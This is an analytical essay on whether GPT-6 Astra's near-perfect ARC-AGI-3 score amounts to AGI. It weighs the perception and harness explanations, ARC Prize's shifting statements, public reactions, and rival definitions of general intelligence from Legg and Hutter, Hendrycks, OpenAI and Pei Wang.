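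If this were typical, a low score would often reflect poor perception more than poor learning. But Banwait ran the comparison only once, on one tutorial level. His own agent includes a program that lists the objects on the screen and how they relate to each other. The agent scored 63.5% on the public games with this list and 59.4% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gain would probably be larger if perception were the main obstacle.

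Banwait also uses "perceptual" very broadly. He includes cases where the agent held a false belief about the rules, such as deciding after 739 actions that vc33 could not be solved. His program could compute shapes and distances exactly, but on games it had not been designed around, it identified the object the player controls in only six of 14 cases. A player usually has to act to find out which object it controls, and this is the kind of learning the benchmark is meant to test.

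ARC Prize's evidence against the perception theory comes from a harness built at Duke University, which lets a model use Python code to search and transform its record of the game. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that the text format was not what held models back, and that a harness tuned on a few games does not carry over to others. The first conclusion goes too far. The tr87 result shows that the text contains enough information to play well, but code that transforms frames can also help a model see what is in them, so Banwait could cite the same result as evidence for the perception theory.

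Later results are harder for him to explain. Frieder's agent and Banwait's use versions of the same open model, with the same type of graphics processor and the same nine-hour limit. On the contest's hidden games, Banwait's agent scored 16.53% with its perception program switched on, and Frieder's scored 75.56%. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Astra reached 99.9% with an adapter that only helps it remember.

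## Whether human-level efficiency amounts to general intelligence

Astra matched people on the measure that ARC Prize had linked to AGI, but ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. Whether that is consistent depends on what the foundation promised, and its statements changed between 2025 and 2026.

### What ARC Prize said about AGI

In 2025, when it had built only a few games, ARC Prize wrote on its web page for *ARC-AGI-3* that "We can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system matches human learning efficiency, and that "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." By this standard, human-level learning efficiency is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues treated action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. If they and ARC Prize are both right, Astra has been AGI since September.

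The foundation was more careful in its 2026 paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and calls the gap between current AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target". The definition stays fixed. As machines achieve more of it, the remaining gap changes, and so does the kind of test that can still tell them apart from people. But the foundation also wanted its leaderboard to help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the foundation presented the benchmark as a way to warn of AGI's arrival.

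In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that Astra had surpassed human parity but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It cited three features of the games: they are deterministic (the same move in the same situation always has the same result), closed-ended (each level has a fixed way to win), and narrow in scope and format compared with the real world. ARC Prize said it had stated at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

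These are good reasons, but they all applied in 2025 too. The games were just as narrow when the foundation advertised them that year as the first test to measure "human-like intelligence" in AI.

The definition covers every skill that people can learn, while the benchmark is a sample of small games. A system that can learn any human skill should be able to learn these games too, so failure is evidence against AGI, but success leaves the other skills untested. Success would be stronger evidence of AGI if the games were representative of what people learn, as the route of a driving test is of everyday driving. But one studio designed all of the games, on one kind of grid, without language, for sessions of about 20 minutes. People also learn languages and trades over several years, often from teachers and books, and from situations where nobody can say exactly what counts as winning.

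Matching human action efficiency in ARC-AGI-3's games is strong evidence that Astra learns small systems of rules quickly, but much weaker evidence about its other abilities. ARC Prize is right not to call this AGI, but it was a mistake to equate action efficiency in these games with human learning efficiency in general.

### Reactions to Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the announcement to the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, which is probably too simple an explanation. Brockman did publicize the score, but in the remarks quoted by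 Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, he stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, fill out forms and work through spreadsheets. That argument is about useful work and does not depend on how Astra performed in ARC-AGI-3's games.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested it was "sort of" here. Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it.

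Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a digest of launch posts, reports that Chollet said Astra had saturated the benchmark about twice as fast as he expected. He took the rise from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months as a sign of rapid progress in agentic abilities. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also now expects AGI sooner. In February he had predicted that the benchmark would last about a year, and that scores would climb fast if the big laboratories targeted it directly. The rapid rise could therefore reflect general progress, direct targeting of the benchmark, or both. His co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

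The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also responded on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and felt vindicated by its use of symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. But he considered it unknown how robust this ability was, and called this "THE key question". He expected the system to perform best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He labelled all of this very tentative. Three more models have since scored above 97% with the Provider Adapter, so the result was not specific to one system. But they played the same kind of game, so his question about the real world remains open.

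Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no example. Even one would count heavily against Astra under ARC Prize's definition, provided the child had to learn the task and Astra had the same chance to learn it.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary on Astra, accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts. It cites Marcus, who helped develop a definition of AGI but then pointed to ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. Marcus made the bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, before the definition appeared in 2025, so the order of events doesn't support the charge. Forrester also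 objects that some of the tasks are beyond most people, which doesn't depend on the dates.

ARC Prize can answer that it always meant to replace its tests. In January 2025, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, so passing it was never supposed to prove much. A few weeks earlier, after o3's high score, he had written that we will know AGI is here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This criterion gives the series an end point. Without one, its designers could keep replacing the test forever, and no machine could ever pass.

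*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also offers a useful standard for judging such changes. A revision should leave a record, apply to future results instead of known ones, and keep old results interpretable. Aguilera Briones finds that ARC Prize versioned and justified the change from its first test to its second and applied it only to later results, but that scores on the two are not directly comparable. ARC Prize also keeps much of the control over future changes. Astra's result on the old test still stands, so by this standard ARC Prize may introduce a harder one.

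The next test could still raise the bar for AGI. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) reports that Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap and that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it. Latent Space reports that Chollet plans to release the test in early 2027. ARC Prize had already argued in its 2026 paper, before Astra's success, that machines fell short of AGI partly because efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" was well out of their reach.

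But it is unclear how much invention human-level intelligence requires. Bauschard describes a thought experiment by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in which developers train a system only on knowledge available in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. Nearly every human being would fail this test. The phrase "any skill a human can" acquire could refer to an ordinary person or to Einstein. ARC Prize has so far used ordinary people, and required that at least two of them solve each task. Dropping that rule in ARC-AGI-4 would change the standard, but if the rule stays, any task that machines fail will be one that ordinary people can solve.

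### Slow learners and low ceilings

Another objection is to the definition itself. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a job, and a machine needs 100,000. If both start with equally few priors and face equal difficulty, the machine is about a hundredth as intelligent as the person on Chollet's measure. But its owner can run 10,000 copies that share what they learn. Together they collect 100,000 hours of practice in ten hours, after which all 10,000 can do the job.

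This example is realistic. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 this way, and language models read far more text in training than anyone could in a lifetime. Aguilera Briones makes the related point that a machine can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to scale, without matching their cognition. If AGI means a machine that can do most human work, human-level learning efficiency may not be necessary.

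Chollet replies that this confuses intelligence with its product. In an interview quoted by Gurevich, he calls intelligence a process and skill "the output of that process". High skill at a fixed set of jobs is weak evidence of what will happen when the jobs change.

How much learning efficiency matters depends on whether a machine can multiply its experience. Ten thousand copies can practise ten thousand games at once, but the first week of a new epidemic happens only once, and a simulation would help only if somebody already knew how the disease behaved. A slow learner has no substitute for efficiency in such cases, but it has many in routine work, where it needs to learn each routine only once. The efficiency in Chollet's definition is therefore a real advantage, but a machine could transform most of the economy without it.

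The opposite case is a machine that learns simple things very quickly but never masters anything difficult. In Chollet's formula, a task adds to a system's intelligence only if the system reaches the required skill, so this machine would score zero on every hard task in the scope. ARC-AGI-3 has no tasks that take people months to learn, so a system could get a perfect score whether or not it could master such tasks.

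### Rival definitions

Other definitions lead to different conclusions about Astra because they use different criteria. Four are directly relevant to Chollet's. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published one in 2007, and Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, proposed another in 2025. The other two come from OpenAI's charter and the AI researcher Pei Wang.

| Definition | What counts | Standard | Reason |
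|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficiency at acquiring skills | People | Developers can buy skill with data or built-in knowledge |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward earned across all computable environments | An absolute scale | A definition should apply to any possible mind |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Ten cognitive abilities, scored one by one | A well-educated adult | Psychologists have long studied and tested these abilities in people |
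| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Human workers | The effect on work is what matters to society |
| Pei Wang | Adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources | No human threshold | Every real system faces these limits |

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its universal intelligence is

**the sum over all environments of 2^(−H) × expected total reward**

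where H is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments count most. One whose program is ten bits longer than another's has 1/1,024 of the weight. Efficient learning helps an agent here as well, because it loses rewards while it is still working out what to do. But the formula makes no deduction for what the agent knew beforehand, so built-in solutions count in full. It also rewards success in countless environments that no human would care about, and H makes it as uncomputable as Chollet's formula. Astra's result covers a tiny part of this sum.

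Hendrycks and his co-authors start from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, which includes knowledge, reasoning and several kinds of memory, and require a system to match an educated adult on all of them. The models they tested in 2025 had a "jagged" profile, with strong knowledge and serious weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests one of these abilities, reasoning about new problems. It provides almost no evidence of whether a model can remember next month what it learned today. A difficulty with Hendrycks's approach, according to Aguilera Briones, is that a test shown to measure an ability in people may measure something else in a machine.

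OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition usefully measures something most people care about. But Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that wages, regulation and institutions help determine what counts as valuable work. A society could then bring AGI closer by changing what it pays for, even if the machines stayed the same. Whether Astra meets this definition depends on how much work it can take over, which its game scores don't measure.

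Wang's definition is the closest to Chollet's, since both equate intelligence with adapting to what one wasn't prepared for, but Wang also counts time and computing power among the scarce resources. A machine that thought for a week before each move would lose no points on ARC-AGI-3 for the delay, but it would adapt poorly by Wang's standard. His definition also sets no endpoint, so we can't use it to judge when AGI has arrived.

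Gurevich doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, and notes that some critics ask how such a definition accounts for creativity. Chollet could answer that inventors also have to cope with something new. That covers part of creativity, but not choosing what to work on. Players don't make that choice in the games, because each game has a set goal even when they aren't told what it is.

Aguilera Briones worries that the ARC approach defines intelligence too narrowly, around one class of puzzle, and so measures aptitude for those puzzles. The paper, published in June 2026, relies on results from 2025, when competition entries still failed most of ARC-AGI-2. At that time, the danger of such a narrow test was that a generally intelligent machine might fail it. Since Astra, the danger has been that a machine might pass without being generally intelligent. Defenders of ARC reply that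 the tasks are varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them has a real weakness. This is a good reason to take failure seriously, but it doesn't show that a machine that passes is generally intelligent.

### From closed games to open-ended work

If the games measure a general ability to learn, models that do well on them should also improve elsewhere. The evidence from Astra's launch, collected by Latent Space, is mixed. Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, but both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which covers knowledge, coding and reading. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence could explain the equal scores, since much of the index tests what a model already knows. The equal scores could also mean that the progress in the games was narrow.

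Other results suggest that Astra's abilities transfer to other tasks. Astra finished a Pokémon game in about 18 hours, compared with 96 for Sol. It also solved two problems from a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. No earlier model had solved any of them. The solutions count as original work, but the problems were precisely stated and a computer could check the proofs, which are the conditions under which Marcus expected models to do best.

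Artificial Analysis found that Astra made no consistent gain over Sol in professional work, which is more open-ended. TNW reports that Astra's Elo rating rose by about 80 points for long-running knowledge work but fell by about as much on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of them.

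Astra's progress in the games therefore did not carry over evenly to professional work. This is only weak evidence against a general ability to learn, because success at such tasks also depends on knowledge and presentation. In the long-running work, according to Latent Space, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse.

None of these results comes from work in which the model had to choose its own question. ARC Prize is exploring ways to evaluate open-ended innovation. A fair test would take a model that plays at human level and give it a research problem whose solution appeared only after the model was trained, so that it could not already know the answer. The test would also need a different human baseline, because the one for ARC-AGI-3 comes from members of the public, few of whom could do such research.
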